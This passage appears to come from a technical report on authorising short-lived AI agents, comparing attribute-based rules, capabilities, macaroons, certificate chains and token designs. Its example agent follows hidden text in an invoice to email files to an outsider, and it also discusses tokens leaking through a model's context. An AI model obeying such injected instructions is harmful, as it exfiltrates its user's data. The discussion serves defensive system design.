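Looking facts up for every request takes time, but the rules themselves take almost none. Cutler and colleagues timed Cedar with all its data already in memory. The median was 4 to 5 microseconds for a file-sharing application and about 11 microseconds for one modelled on GitHub. (Most of them worked at Amazon, and on their three examples Cedar ran between 29 and 81 times faster than two rival languages.)

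Having many policies can slow a decision. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) measured an evaluator that reads every policy in turn, with the matching one placed last. Its median time rose from 0.06 milliseconds with 10 policies to 17.2 milliseconds with 5,000. Cedar can avoid most of this work by indexing policies under the principal or resource they name and evaluating only those that could apply, but the reading rule above names neither. Cutler and colleagues found that the index gave no benefit for two of their own examples for this reason, so indexing helps least with the general rules that make ABAC attractive.

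Fetching attributes takes far longer than evaluating them. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, two live lookups took medians of 6.92 and 6.70 milliseconds, and the whole decision took 19.25 milliseconds. One decision in twenty took more than about 52 milliseconds. Reusing answers for five seconds cut the added time per tool call from 20.4 milliseconds to 0.05 or less, but allowed the stale decisions described above.

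Complete systems for agents are even slower. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* reports median times from 39.5 milliseconds, with the check in a library, to 91.8 milliseconds, with the check on the MCP connection. These times include writing an audit record, and the MCP figure also includes forwarding allowed calls to a dummy tool. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a check that runs in the cloud, excluding the network trip from the user's machine, and 174 milliseconds for one that runs locally. The local check is slower because it runs as a separate Python process, which adds overhead that better engineering could presumably reduce.

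Delay alone is a weak argument against using ABAC for agents. Alice's job needs twelve reads and one email, so even at 174 milliseconds each, the checks would add about 2.3 seconds to a run of several minutes. Tool calls themselves typically take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds, according to *Before the Tool Call*.

Load is a more serious concern, because many agents may share one decision point. *ARACDE* (2026) placed a Cedar server in front of two databases. The server handled 1,000 requests a second, 99 per cent of them in under 15 milliseconds, and the databases' median throughput fell by only 1.3 and 3.9 per cent. When the researchers overloaded the server, however, the slowest successful requests took 22 to 25 seconds. A company can add more servers, but it has to plan for peak load, which agents can create very quickly.

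### Knowing what a policy allows

Several simple rules together can also have effects that nobody intended, which are harder to measure. In the hospital policy described above, for example, only one of the three rules, as printed in pseudocode, permits anything, and it applies only to critical patients. So nothing in the policy lets a doctor read the record of a stable patient on the doctor's own ward. Yet Ferraiolo and colleagues include that access in their list of the resulting permissions. If specialists can miss this in a policy of three rules, an administrator with several hundred is unlikely to spot such problems by eye.

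It is also hard for an auditor to find out who can read a given file. Ferraiolo and colleagues report that this kind of review is NP-complete for policies written as logical formulas, including XACML's. Roughly, this means that every known method may need a search that grows exponentially with the size of the policy. NGAC does better because a program can follow the links in the graph, and the known method for doing so takes time proportional to the part of the graph that concerns the user.

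Cedar's designers kept the formulas but restricted the language so that a program can analyse them. A tool translates a set of policies into a mathematical formula that describes every possible request and every possible set of attribute values. A solver then searches for a counterexample. To check that a new policy set allows nothing that the old one forbade, for instance, the solver looks for a case where

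new policy = allow AND old policy = deny.

If there is no such case, the administrator has a proof before the new policy decides any real request. Ordinary tests can't provide this, because they cover only the requests that somebody thought to try. The translation is sound (it misses no counterexamples) and complete (it raises no false alarms). It is also decidable, so the solver can in principle always reach an answer. Cutler and colleagues note that the equivalent problem for Datalog, the basis of the rival language Rego, is undecidable.

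In one example, an application for shared to-do lists has policies that let any user create lists and view the lists they own, and a separate policy that forbids interns to create lists. A developer replaces these with a single rule that leaves interns out. The solver finds an intern who could view his own lists under the original policies but can't under the new rule. The new rule passes the check for added access because it allows nothing new, but it fails the stricter check that both versions allow exactly the same requests.

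Encoding and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough to run the check whenever a person or program edits a policy. It also makes NP-completeness less of a concern, since that describes the worst case. But the timings come from three example applications with small policy sets, so they don't show how long a large company's policies would take.

Alice's company would benefit most from proving that no agent can ever open a payroll file, whatever other rules people add. The payroll rule makes this provable, but only for files whose "kind" is "payroll". If someone has labelled the payroll spreadsheet "invoice", an agent may still be able to read it.

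## How does a capability work, and how is it narrowed and passed on?

A capability for invoice 7 avoids this labelling problem, because it picks out one particular file. An agent that holds capabilities for twelve invoices and nothing else can't open the payroll spreadsheet, whatever its "kind" attribute happens to be. (A capability for a whole folder gives less protection, since someone may have saved the wrong file there.)

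A capability both names a resource and grants permission to use it. The helper can't ask for a file without presenting its permission for that file, so the system never has to search through everything the helper is allowed to do. Supporters of capabilities consider this pairing the solution to the confused deputy problem.

The W3C Credentials Community Group's *Authorization Capabilities for Linked Data*, a draft web standard, explains capabilities with a car key. Alyssa's car starts for whoever has the key, so it needs no record of who she is. She gives her roommate Ben a second key, which she can disable remotely. Ben gives a parking valet a third key that works for only five kilometres. If Alyssa disables Ben's key, the valet's key stops working too, because it derives from Ben's.

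Delegation means passing some of one's authority to someone else, and attenuation means narrowing that authority on the way. Alan Karp, quoted in Deville's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, points out that if a president's authority passed down the chain of command without attenuation, every private would have permission to launch nuclear weapons.

### What stops someone from forging one

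A capability can't limit access if its holder can forge another or add permissions to it. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), the DIF draft discussed earlier, classifies capability systems by the component that prevents both.

In an operating system, that component can be the kernel, the core program that controls memory and devices. seL4 is a small kernel built around capabilities. Each program has a table of capabilities in memory that only the kernel can write to, and it refers to each capability by its position in the table, as in "read from slot 3". If a program tries to use an empty slot, such as slot 900, the request fails. A program can give another program a weaker copy of a capability, but it must request that copy from the kernel.

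FreeBSD, a Unix-like system, has a similar mechanism called Capsicum. Unix programs already refer to open files by small numbers called file descriptors. Under Capsicum, a program can enter a mode where it can no longer open files by name and can use only the descriptors it already holds or receives from another program. It can also give up rights on a descriptor, for example by keeping "read" and dropping "write".

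CHERI moves the enforcement into the processor. An ordinary pointer is just a memory address, so a faulty or malicious program can calculate a pointer to memory it shouldn't access. A CHERI pointer also contains bounds and permissions, and the hardware marks it as genuine with a separate one-bit tag. If a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and won't use the result as a pointer. Programs can shrink a pointer's bounds but can't extend them.

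Programming languages can do the same job without special hardware. Mark Miller developed this approach under the name "object capabilities". In a memory-safe language, code can't turn a number into a reference to an object. It can use an object only if it created the object, started with a reference to it, or received a reference from code that already had one. If the language also has no global functions for opening files or network connections, a piece of code has only the authority its references give it.

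Attenuation is then ordinary programming. Here is a function in JavaScript that takes the invoice folder and returns a weaker object for helper 2:

```
function batch2(folder) {
  return {
    read(n) {
      if ([5, 6, 7, 8].includes(n)) return folder.read(n);
      throw new Error("refused");
    }
  };
}
```

The helper gets an object with a single method, "read", which works for four invoices. The helper has no reference to the folder that holds them.

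All of these forms need a trusted kernel, processor or language runtime. Alice's agents mostly call servers that other people run, so they need capabilities that still work as plain data sent over a network.

An opaque token is the simplest of these. The server generates a long random string and keeps a table of what each string allows. With 128 random bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings, so nobody will guess a valid one. Deville's example is a document shared with "anyone with the link". The main drawback is that the holder can't narrow the token, because the server stores its permissions. To give a helper less access, the main agent has to ask the server for a new string.

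Other tokens carry their terms with them and rely on cryptography to prevent tampering. SPKI, a design from the 1990s, used signed certificates. Each one listed the key that granted a permission, the key that received it, the permission, the dates it was valid, and whether the receiver could pass it on. Zagidulin and Caballero trace the newer formats zCap and UCAN to the same tradition.

### A macaroon, step by step

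*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The token needs only one cryptographic tool, HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short, random-looking value. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but nobody without it can produce the right value for a new message or work backwards from a value to the key.

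Suppose the file store has a secret root key *K*, and Alice asks it for a token that lets the main agent read the invoice folder. The store picks an identifier, "grant 58", and calculates:

```
sig0 = HMAC(K,    "grant 58")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "folder = invoices")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "operation = read")
```

Each result is the key for the next line. The two conditions, called caveats, must hold whenever someone uses the token. The store gives the main agent the identifier, both caveats and sig2, and keeps *K*, sig0 and sig1 secret.

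At 10:03 the main agent starts helper 2 and wants to give it four files for five minutes. It already has sig2, so it can continue the chain:

```
sig3 = HMAC(sig2, "file in {5, 6, 7, 8}")
sig4 = HMAC(sig3, "time < 10:08")
```

It sends helper 2 the identifier, all four caveats and sig4. Neither Alice nor the file store takes part. At 10:04 the helper asks for invoice 7 and includes the macaroon in its request. The store then does the following:

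1. It uses the identifier "grant 58" to find *K*.
2. It recalculates the chain from sig0 to sig4, using the caveats in the token.
3. It compares its result with the sig4 that came with the request, and refuses if they differ.
4. It checks every caveat against the request. The file is in the invoice folder, the operation is a read, the file is one of the four, and 10:04 is before 10:08, so the store returns the invoice.

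Suppose the helper wants more time and deletes the last caveat. The shortened token needs sig3 as its final value, but the helper has only sig4, which the main agent calculated from sig3. Recovering sig3 would mean running HMAC in reverse. Changing "10:08" to "18:00" also fails, because calculating the new final value requires sig3 as a key. Deleting the file list would require sig2.

The helper can add a caveat, because it has sig4 and needs nothing else to continue the chain. It could even add "file in {1, 2, …, 12}" and get a valid signature. This wouldn't help, because the store requires every caveat to hold, including the earlier list of four. If *R*(*n*) is the set of requests that a macaroon with *n* caveats allows, then

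*R*(*n*) = *R*(*n* − 1) ∩ {requests that satisfy caveat *n*}

and an intersection is never larger than either of its parts. The store therefore never has to ask whether a helper's rights are smaller than its parent's. An unfamiliar caveat is safe too, since in Birgisson and colleagues' procedure the store accepts only caveats that it has confirmed to be true.

A macaroon allows whatever its caveats don't exclude. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a "delete" operation. Nobody had a reason to write "operation = read" into the old macaroons, so they would allow deletion. Birgisson and colleagues recommend that the service refuse the new operation by default, or write its own version number into each macaroon as a caveat.

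To email Bob, the main agent also needs a separate macaroon from the mail service, with the caveat "recipients = Bob only". A caveat can't enforce the limit of one message because, like a Cedar policy, it tests a single request and can't count. The mail service could instead keep a database row for each macaroon's identifier and delete the row after the first message, so that the macaroon no longer works.

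The service can't check some conditions itself. For example, Alice's company might want its approval service to confirm each outgoing message, even though the mail service isn't set up to work with it. Birgisson and colleagues' main innovation, the third-party caveat, makes such conditions possible. Whoever adds the caveat picks a fresh random key and encrypts it twice, once for the approval service along with the condition to check, and once under the macaroon's current signature, so that the mail service can recover it later. Once the approval service has confirmed that the condition is met, it uses the fresh key to create a small second macaroon. The agent has to tie this to the first macaroon before sending both, or a dishonest service that received the approval could reuse it elsewhere. The mail service then recovers the key and checks the second macaroon in the usual way.

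A serious limitation of macaroons is that checking one requires the root key, and anyone with that key can create a macaroon with any powers. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) gives this as a reason for building an alternative, because a company with many services would have to give each of them the key, and a thief would need to break into only one to steal it. Birgisson and colleagues admit the problem, and say that the only real advantages of macaroons over SPKI-style certificates are efficiency and ease of adoption.

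On their test server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, an RSA signature took 458, and generating a new RSA key pair took 54,000. Even the RSA signature was much faster than a live attribute lookup, which took several milliseconds in the tests described earlier. Key generation was the main obstacle, because a certificate design may need a new key pair for every helper. Newer signature methods generate keys far faster, so speed is now a weaker argument for macaroons. They also have no formal standard, as Madden (2024) notes in *Macaroons*.

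### A chain of signatures

Certificate designs replace the shared secret with pairs of keys. The private key makes signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. Each link in the chain names the next holder's public key and the rights that holder gets, and the previous holder signs it. For Alice's job, the chain to helper 2 looks like this:

| | Signed by | Gives rights to | Rights | Expires |
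|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Link 1** | Alice | main agent | read anything in the invoice folder | 10:15 |
| **Link 2** | main agent | helper 2 | read invoices 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 10:08 |
| **Request** | helper 2 | | read invoice 7 | |

The file store has a record that Alice's key may read the folder. (In a real company the chain would probably start with the company's own key, and Alice would be its first link.) Write *R*₀ for the rights in that record, *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the rights in the two links, and *t* for the current time. The store accepts the request if all of these hold:

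- Alice's public key verifies the signature on link 1, the main agent's verifies link 2, and helper 2's verifies the request.
- *R*₂ ⊆ *R*₁ ⊆ *R*₀, so no link grants more than the one before it.
- *t* is before the expiry time of every link.
- The request falls within *R*₂.

At 10:04 all the conditions hold. If helper 2 asks for invoice 9, the last condition fails. If it edits link 2 to include invoice 9, the main agent's signature no longer matches. If it adds a link 3, with its own genuine signature, that grants an accomplice the whole folder, the store refuses because *R*₃ is larger than *R*₂. If it presents only link 1, the request must be signed with the main agent's key, which the helper doesn't have.

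The right to email Bob works the same way. Alice signs a link that lets the main agent send mail to Bob's address, and the main agent never signs a further link for the helpers.

As with macaroons, the main agent can create a helper's link without contacting anyone if it has the helper's public key. Zagidulin and Caballero found that this distinguishes zCap and UCAN from OAuth, where each further delegation requires an exchange with a server.

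The subset test (⊆) is harder to program than to write down, because the verifier needs a rule for what counts as "smaller". In zCap, a link in the delegation chain may extend its parent's web address. W3C's *Restarting work on the zCap (Authorization Capabilities) work item*, a mailing-list discussion, gives the example of a senior lawyer with access to ".../legal" who lets a junior lawyer read ".../legal/contracts". The verifier has to compare whole path segments. Otherwise, a grant for "/invoices" would also cover "/invoices-private".

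Each zCap has exactly one target, so helper 2 would need four zCaps, or one for a subfolder containing only its four invoices. UCAN is more flexible. Its links grant commands, such as "/crud/read", and can restrict the arguments of a command, for example to a list of files. In KYA-OS, a DIF design for agents that use MCP, the target is a whole server and stays the same along the chain, so a link can narrow only the actions, the dates and a few standard limits such as a maximum payment. Restricting a helper to four files would mean inventing actions with names like "read-invoice-5".

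A chain can also pass every test without enforcing what its owner wanted. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a travel-planning agent with a $5,000 budget that gives a flight-booking agent $1,500 of it. This is a valid attenuation. But the planner could give four agents $1,500 each, and all four chains would be valid even though the agents could spend $6,000 between them. Verifiers check one chain at a time, so someone has to keep a running total across all of them. The same problem arises if the main agent passes its right to send one message to Bob to all three helpers, because each helper could then send one.

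Biscuit combines features of macaroons and certificate chains. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. The Eclipse Foundation's *Biscuit authentication and authorization token* (2019) explains that each block's signature covers the block's contents and the public key for the next block. The token also contains the private key for signing that next block. Any holder can therefore add a block of further checks, but can't remove the latest block without the previous private key, which the previous holder didn't pass on. A holder can "seal" a Biscuit by replacing the private key with a final signature, after which nobody can narrow it further.

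In the documentation's example, the first block grants four rights over three files. The holder appends a check that the file is "file1" and the operation is "read". The new token still allows reading file1, but no longer allows writing to it or reading file2. The addition increases the token's size from 249 bytes to 385. Later blocks can't add rights, because the service looks for rights only in the first block.

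| | Macaroon | Biscuit | zCap or UCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can check it** | services with the secret root key | anyone with the issuer's public key | anyone with the public keys in the chain |
| **How a holder narrows it** | adds a caveat | adds a block of checks | signs a new link |
| **Giver needs the receiver's key** | no | no | yes |
| **A copy is enough to use it** | yes, unless a caveat requires a key | yes, unless a check requires a key | no |

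### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

The last row of the table distinguishes bearer tokens from proof-of-possession tokens. A bearer token works for whoever presents it. With proof of possession, the presenter must also show that they hold a particular private key, usually by signing the request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

zCap requests work this way in practice. According to the Interop Alliance's *zCap (Authorization Capabilities) Developer's Guide*, the client includes the capability in the request and signs the request with its own key. In UCAN, an unsigned request isn't valid at all. A signature alone doesn't stop an eavesdropper from sending the same signed request again, so designs add further protections. KYA-OS gives each proof a lifetime of at most sixty seconds and a number that the server accepts only once.

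Existing tokens can gain the same protection. A macaroon can carry a caveat that requires a signature from a particular key. DPoP, an addition to OAuth, has the client sign the method and address of each request. OAuth's current security guidance recommends such measures but does not require them, and Zagidulin and Caballero report that most deployments still issue plain bearer tokens.

Zagidulin and Caballero take a "strong stance" that bearer tokens are dangerous anywhere in a system for agents, mainly because tokens tend to end up in logs and in the text a model is working on, so an agent can leak them. This is persuasive, but proof of possession helps only if the agent can't leak the private key in the same way. They conclude that a simpler, more predictable program should hold the key and sign for the agent. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a "wallet" that runs as a separate process.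 The agent asks it for a signature and never sees the key, so an injected instruction can't make the agent reveal it. The wallet can still sign a harmful request that falls within the agent's rights. KYA-OS, by contrast, leaves the key with the agent by default, even though it was designed for agents.

Bearer tokens do have a practical advantage because the main agent can give one to a helper that has no key yet. A macaroon that expires in five minutes may be good enough for a helper that will exist for five minutes and can read four invoices, but probably not for one that can make payments.

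Proof of possession also doesn't prevent deliberate sharing. A helper can lend out its key, or make requests on an accomplice's behalf and forward the results. Zagidulin and Caballero therefore don't consider it a flaw for a format to lack a "do not delegate" rule. They think such a rule only leads to hidden delegation.

### How narrow should a capability be?

These designs don't require capabilities to be narrow. Alice could sign a link that gives the main agent the right to "use the email service", and the signatures, the subset test and the expiry time would all still work correctly. If the agent then followed the hidden text in invoice 9 and tried to send the folder to an outside address, the email service would accept the request because the agent has the right to use it.

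A capability this broad has lost the pairing of permission and target that makes capabilities useful. It identifies the mail service, but the recipient is what matters, and the agent supplies that separately as ordinary text. Within the mail service, the agent has the same ambient authority as a program running under Alice's account. The remaining benefits are that the capability expires and doesn't extend to her payroll access. Zagidulin and Caballero acknowledge that a capability for a broad command or a web-address prefix gives correspondingly weaker protection against confused deputies.

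UCAN's conditions can restrict who receives a message. An example on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language, lets Bob use a mail service only for addresses at example.com. These conditions are easy to get wrong, though. The example in the UCAN specification requires only that at least one recipient have an address at example.com. An agent under that condition could send Alice's invoices to anyone, as long as it also included someone at example.com.

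The example has another gap. It restricts the "to" field, but the specification also shows messages with a "cc" field, and a condition on one has no effect on the other. A safer set of conditions for Alice's job would be:

```
["==", ".from", "alice@example.com"]
["==", ".to",   ["bob@example.com"]]
["==", ".cc?",  null]
```

The second line requires the list of recipients to be exactly Bob, and the third forbids a "cc" list. If the mail service also supports "bcc", the conditions need a fourth line. Whoever writes them has to know every argument through which data could leave, much as the author of an attribute-based rule has to know which attributes matter.

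Two narrow capabilities can together allow something nobody intended. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) points out that a tool for reading files and a tool for sending email may each be harmless but can leak data when combined. Alice's main agent can read the invoice folder and can email Bob, who has no permission to read that folder. Neither capability stops the agent from pasting all twelve invoices into its message to him. That may not matter much with Bob, but it shows that these capabilities limit where the agent can send information without limiting what it sends.

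Very narrow capabilities have drawbacks. Deville warns that if every small step needs its own grant, people have to approve requests constantly, or agents have to keep asking each other for permissions. Narrow grants are also hard to define in advance for needs that arise partway through a task. In one of Deville's examples, an agent books a rental car to match a flight, then needs to cancel the car because the flight becomes unavailable. Nobody could have given it permission to cancel that specific booking before the booking existed, and permission to cancel any booking would be too broad.

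In Deville's solution, the rental service issues a new capability when it makes the booking. This lets the agent cancel booking CAR-123, and no other booking, until the time of pickup. Similarly, when the file store returns Alice's seventh invoice, it could include a capability to read purchase order 31, which the invoice refers to. Helper 2 could then open that order and no others, without a company-wide rule for invoice-checking agents and without interrupting Alice. But the store's developers would have to build this in advance, and decide for Alice that anyone who may read an invoice may also read the purchase order it refers to.

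## What breaks when agents appear and vanish within minutes?

Alice's four agents run for a few minutes and then disappear. Critics of identity-based access control rest much of their case on short lives like these. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Agents are often short-lived, and some exist for only seconds.
2. Creating an account or an access-list entry for each agent therefore doesn't scale.
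3. Credentials designed for long-lived software stay valid after an agent's task has ended, so anyone who finds one can use it.
4. Nobody can fully know in advance which permissions an agent will need, so nobody can settle what least privilege means before the agent runs.
5. Services should therefore check authority that someone delegated for the task, instead of working out permissions from the agent's identity.

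Zagidulin and Caballero make all of these claims except the one about leftover credentials. That one comes from Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the internet-security company Cloudflare. Silverlock describes old credentials left in memory, logs and configuration settings, where an attacker can find and reuse them.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. Access lists need an entry for every agent, but attribute-based rules exist partly to avoid that. Leftover credentials can cause trouble in any system that issues them, including a capability system. Unpredictable needs also make it impossible to write exactly the right capability for an agent.

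### How long agents last

Many individual agent tasks last only seconds. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-week sample of 1.42 million tasks on a large agent platform at the Chinese company Ant Group. The median task was active for 21.1 seconds if a user started it and 7.6 seconds if it started automatically. Only one in a hundred automatic tasks lasted longer than about five minutes.

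Coding tasks take longer, with a median of 8.1 minutes across the 144 that *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured. When an agent handed part of its work to a helper, the helper ran for about 18 seconds on average.

The environments that agents work in last longer still. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. Each agent gets a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run commands and change files. The median sandbox lasted 17.4 or 15.5 minutes, depending on its type, and one in a hundred lasted more than three hours.

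A session is a continuing conversation that may contain several tasks, and it can last overnight. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 coding sessions from a single day and found that the median session was active for 20 per cent of its lifetime. It spent the rest waiting, often for a person to reply or approve a step. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes.

These pauses make it hard to choose an expiry time. The same system cached each session's processed text for five minutes, and 59.4 per cent of sessions lost their cached text at least once. A five-minute credential would expire at least as often, so the system would need a safe way to renew it. A credential that lasted all night would avoid the renewals, but anyone who stole it could use it for the rest of the night.

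How long an agent lasts also depends on what counts as an agent. Silverlock defines an agent as a single run of a single task, so every scheduled run of the same program is a new agent. A company could instead give that program one identity for years. It would then create and delete far fewer identities, but permissions granted for one task would carry over to the next.

There are many agents under either definition. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that covered 13.5 million sessions in one week. One unit of DeepSeek's platform, with nearly 160 servers, starts about three million sandboxes on a typical day and more than 5,000 a second at peak.

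### New agents, new needs and new files

Agents come and go, and their tasks, files and tools change too. Lists, roles and attributes each handle some of these changes well and others badly.

Access lists handle new agents worst. Helper 2 needs an entry on every file it may open, and somebody has to remove each entry afterwards. A role reduces this to one assignment, but something still has to make and end that assignment. For employees, the personnel department does this when somebody joins, changes jobs or leaves. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that agents have no equivalent process, so companies often give them a service account or a person's own login. If an agent uses Alice's login, the logs can't show whether she or the agent opened a file. An attribute-based rule needs no new entry on any file, as long as the decision point can determine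 that helper 2 is an invoice checker.

When helper 2 needs something new, such as purchase order 31, the narrowest change under any of the older models is an access-list entry for this one helper and this one file. A wider role or a new attribute rule would let in every invoice checker. The access list, though older and cruder, does better here if someone with permission to edit it is available within seconds. A capability is just as narrow, but it requires someone who already has access to the order. None of these models can determine whether the helper really needs the order. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, but they don't propose an answer.

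Attribute-based access control has an advantage when new files appear. If a thirteenth invoice arrives at 10:06 and the accounting system labels it correctly, the existing attribute rule covers it. A role with access to the whole folder covers it too. A capability for twelve named invoices does not, and a capability for the folder would also cover everything else people save there. Files can come and go about as fast as agents. In one week, DeepSeek's platform used 102,171 different workspaces, each containing the code for a particular task, in just one of its two main types of sandbox. Attribute rules can also cover new tools. A rule about read-only tools applies to one a developer added this morning, if it is labelled correctly.

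So churn among resources is an argument for attributes and against narrow capabilities, which critics of ABAC rarely mention.

### Counting the entries

Whether separate entries for each agent "scale" depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day over 50 resources, under these assumptions:

- Each run uses one new agent, which no one uses again.
- Each agent needs five of the 50 resources.
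- The runs fall into 20 kinds of task.
- The company owns all the resources, and they all trust one launcher, the program that starts the agents.
- Adding or removing one stored entry counts as one change, and the company removes everything when a run ends.
- Nobody withdraws access early.

With per-agent lists, each run needs five additions and five removals, or 10,000 × 5 × 2 = 100,000 changes a day. With one role for each kind of task, each run needs only one assignment and one removal, or 20,000 changes a day. But shared roles are less precise, because every agent doing the same kind of task gets the same access. To match the precision of the lists, the company would need a separate role for each run, with five permissions and one member. Adding and removing these would take 10,000 × 6 × 2 = 120,000 changes a day, 20,000 more than with lists.

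For ABAC, the number of stored changes depends on where the attributes are kept. The launcher makes 20,000 changes a day if it writes a directory record for each agent and deletes it later, but none if it puts the attributes in a signed credential that expires by itself. Capabilities that expire need no stored changes either, though the launcher signs five of them for each run.

| | Set up once | Stored changes a day | Credentials signed a day |
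|---|---|---|---|
| **Per-agent lists** | nothing | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| **Shared roles** | 20 roles with 100 permissions | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| **A role for each run** | nothing | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| **ABAC, attributes in a directory** | 20 rules, 50 resource labels | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| **ABAC, attributes in a credential** | 20 rules, 50 resource labels | 0 | 10,000 |
| **Capabilities** | 20 task descriptions, 50 grants to the launcher | 0 | 50,000 |

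A launcher that holds capabilities for all 50 resources needs the "task descriptions" in the last row to select which five to give a particular agent. Somebody has to write a description for each kind of task, and the result looks a lot like a set of attribute rules. Capabilities remove the daily changes, but the company still has to make the same 20 policy decisions.

Making 100,000 changes a day by hand, at one minute each, would take about 208 people working eight-hour shifts. Software can make them easily, since they average little more than one a second. Booth and colleagues mention SCIM, an existing standard that automates the creation and removal of identities across systems. The lists would also stay short. If each agent lasted 8.1 minutes, as in the coding tests, an average of about 56 would be running at a time, with about 280 entries between them.

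At this size, then, per-agent entries are too many for human administrators to manage, but not for computers. Subramanian and Sengupta also state that capabilities are easier to scale than access lists when agents are short-lived, but they offer no measurements.

Maintaining lists would be harder on DeepSeek's platform. If every sandbox needed five list entries, the platform would have to add 25,000 entries a second at its busiest. DeepSeek avoids this while still using identities. A central service authorises each request to create a sandbox, using policies that belong to projects, so nobody writes a policy for a single sandbox. An agent can also set up a smaller project inside its own, but it can't grant permissions that it doesn't hold. This is good evidence that identity-based control can keep up when sandboxes appear and vanish very quickly. However, the evidence comes from one company's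 own machines, and these policies govern who may create and manage sandboxes, which is simpler than deciding who may read whose mail.

Failed removals may matter more than the volume. If one removal in a thousand fails, the company in the example accumulates 50 unwanted entries a day, or more than 18,000 a year. These are harmless unless the launcher reuses a name, in which case the new agent inherits the old one's access. Expiry dates avoid this because access ends without anyone having to remove it.

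The example also assumes that the company owns all 50 resources. If ten belong to suppliers, the company can't write to the lists for those ten, and each supplier would have to create accounts for agents it has never heard of. Zagidulin and Caballero consider it a minimum requirement that organisations can express permissions without having accounts on each other's systems. Capabilities and signed attributes can both meet this requirement, but signed attributes also require the organisations to agree on what the attributes mean.

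### When a change arrives too late

An attribute is stale when the decision point uses a value that has since changed at its source. Some staleness is unavoidable if the decision point and the source are on different machines. It matters more with agents because an agent can start and finish before the change reaches the decision point.

Suppose a decision point copies attributes from a directory every 60 seconds, and helper 2 exists for 30 seconds. Just after one copy, the security team marks the helper as suspended. The decision point doesn't receive this change until the next copy, half a minute after the helper has finished. The decision point answers all the helper's requests correctly according to the policy, but the suspension has no effect.

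A change won't always come at the worst moment. Let *L* be the agent's lifetime and *d* the time between copies, and suppose that the change happens at a random point in both. The chance that the agent finishes before the change reaches the decision point is

1 − *L*/(2*d*) if *L* ≤ *d*, and *d*/(2*L*) if *L* > *d*

Here are the results for a 60-second delay, using typical lifetimes from the studies above. The delay itself is an assumption, not a measurement.

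| | Lifetime | Chance the change comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic task on Ant Group's platform** | 7.6 seconds | 94% |
| **Coding agent's helper** | 18 seconds | 85% |
| **Helper 2 in this example** | 30 seconds | 75% |
| **Coding task** | 8.1 minutes | 6% |
| **DeepSeek container sandbox** | 17.4 minutes | 3% |

A 60-second delay in copying attributes is tolerable for an agent that works for several minutes, but it makes the attributes nearly useless for its helpers. Copying them every five seconds would reduce helper 2's figure from 75 per cent to about 8 per cent.

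The same delay can also stop an agent from starting work. If the launcher writes helper 2's attributes to the directory at 10:03:00 and the decision point next copies them at 10:03:40, the decision point has no attributes for helper 2 during the agent's entire life and refuses all its requests. If agents started at random times, this would happen to half of those that live for 30 seconds. The decision point could avoid this by looking up any agent missing from its copy, which would take several milliseconds.

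Researchers who work on "stale-safe" authorization accept that a distributed system can't eliminate staleness, and try to limit the damage. Their weaker requirement is that the system confirmed the permission recently, within a stated time limit. The stronger one is that the system confirmed it after the request arrived and before acting on the request. In the example, copying every 60 seconds can meet the weaker requirement with a 60-second limit, but the suspended helper still gets its files. Meeting the stronger requirement would take a live lookup for every request, or a wait for the next copy, which might not arrive before the helper is gone.

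Google's Zanzibar, the relationship-based system, handles a related problem about the order of changes. Suppose Alice removes Carol from a folder and then saves a confidential memo there. If a server checks the new memo against the old permissions, Carol can still read it. To prevent this, Zanzibar issues a marker that the application stores with each new version of a document. When somebody asks for that version, the check must use permissions at least as recent as the marker. Checks on older documents can still use older copies of the permissions, so most checks remain fast.

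Silverlock applies a stricter rule to permission changes during a task. When an agent asks for sensitive data, the program that relays its tool calls holds the data back while the agent's permissions shrink. Each enforcement point must stop using the old permissions, clear its saved answers, and confirm that it has the new version. The agent gets the data only after all of them have confirmed. For the changes it covers, this rule prevents the agent from using its old permissions once it has the data, but one unresponsive component will halt the task.

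Capabilities can also go stale. Zagidulin and Caballero found that every system they compared needs a connection to some enforcement point before a withdrawal takes effect, and that none specifies how withdrawal works when the network is down. Under AAuth, a draft protocol for agents, services keep using saved verification keys for up to 24 hours after failing to fetch new ones. It is convenient for a service to check a signature without contacting anyone, but it also means the service may not learn that the signature is out of date.

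Short lives also limit how old an agent's attributes can get. If the launcher signs helper 2's attributes at 10:03:00 and the credential expires at 10:03:30, services never use attributes more than 30 seconds old, while the directory copy can be a minute old. Facts about files and circumstances, such as a file's classification or the threat level, can still change during those 30 seconds, so the decision point needs a separate, fresh source for them.

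### Attributes issued at launch

Supporters of ABAC can therefore answer most of the churn argument by issuing attributes when an agent starts. The tools for this already exist, because cloud companies ran short-lived programs long before AI agents. They call a running program a workload.

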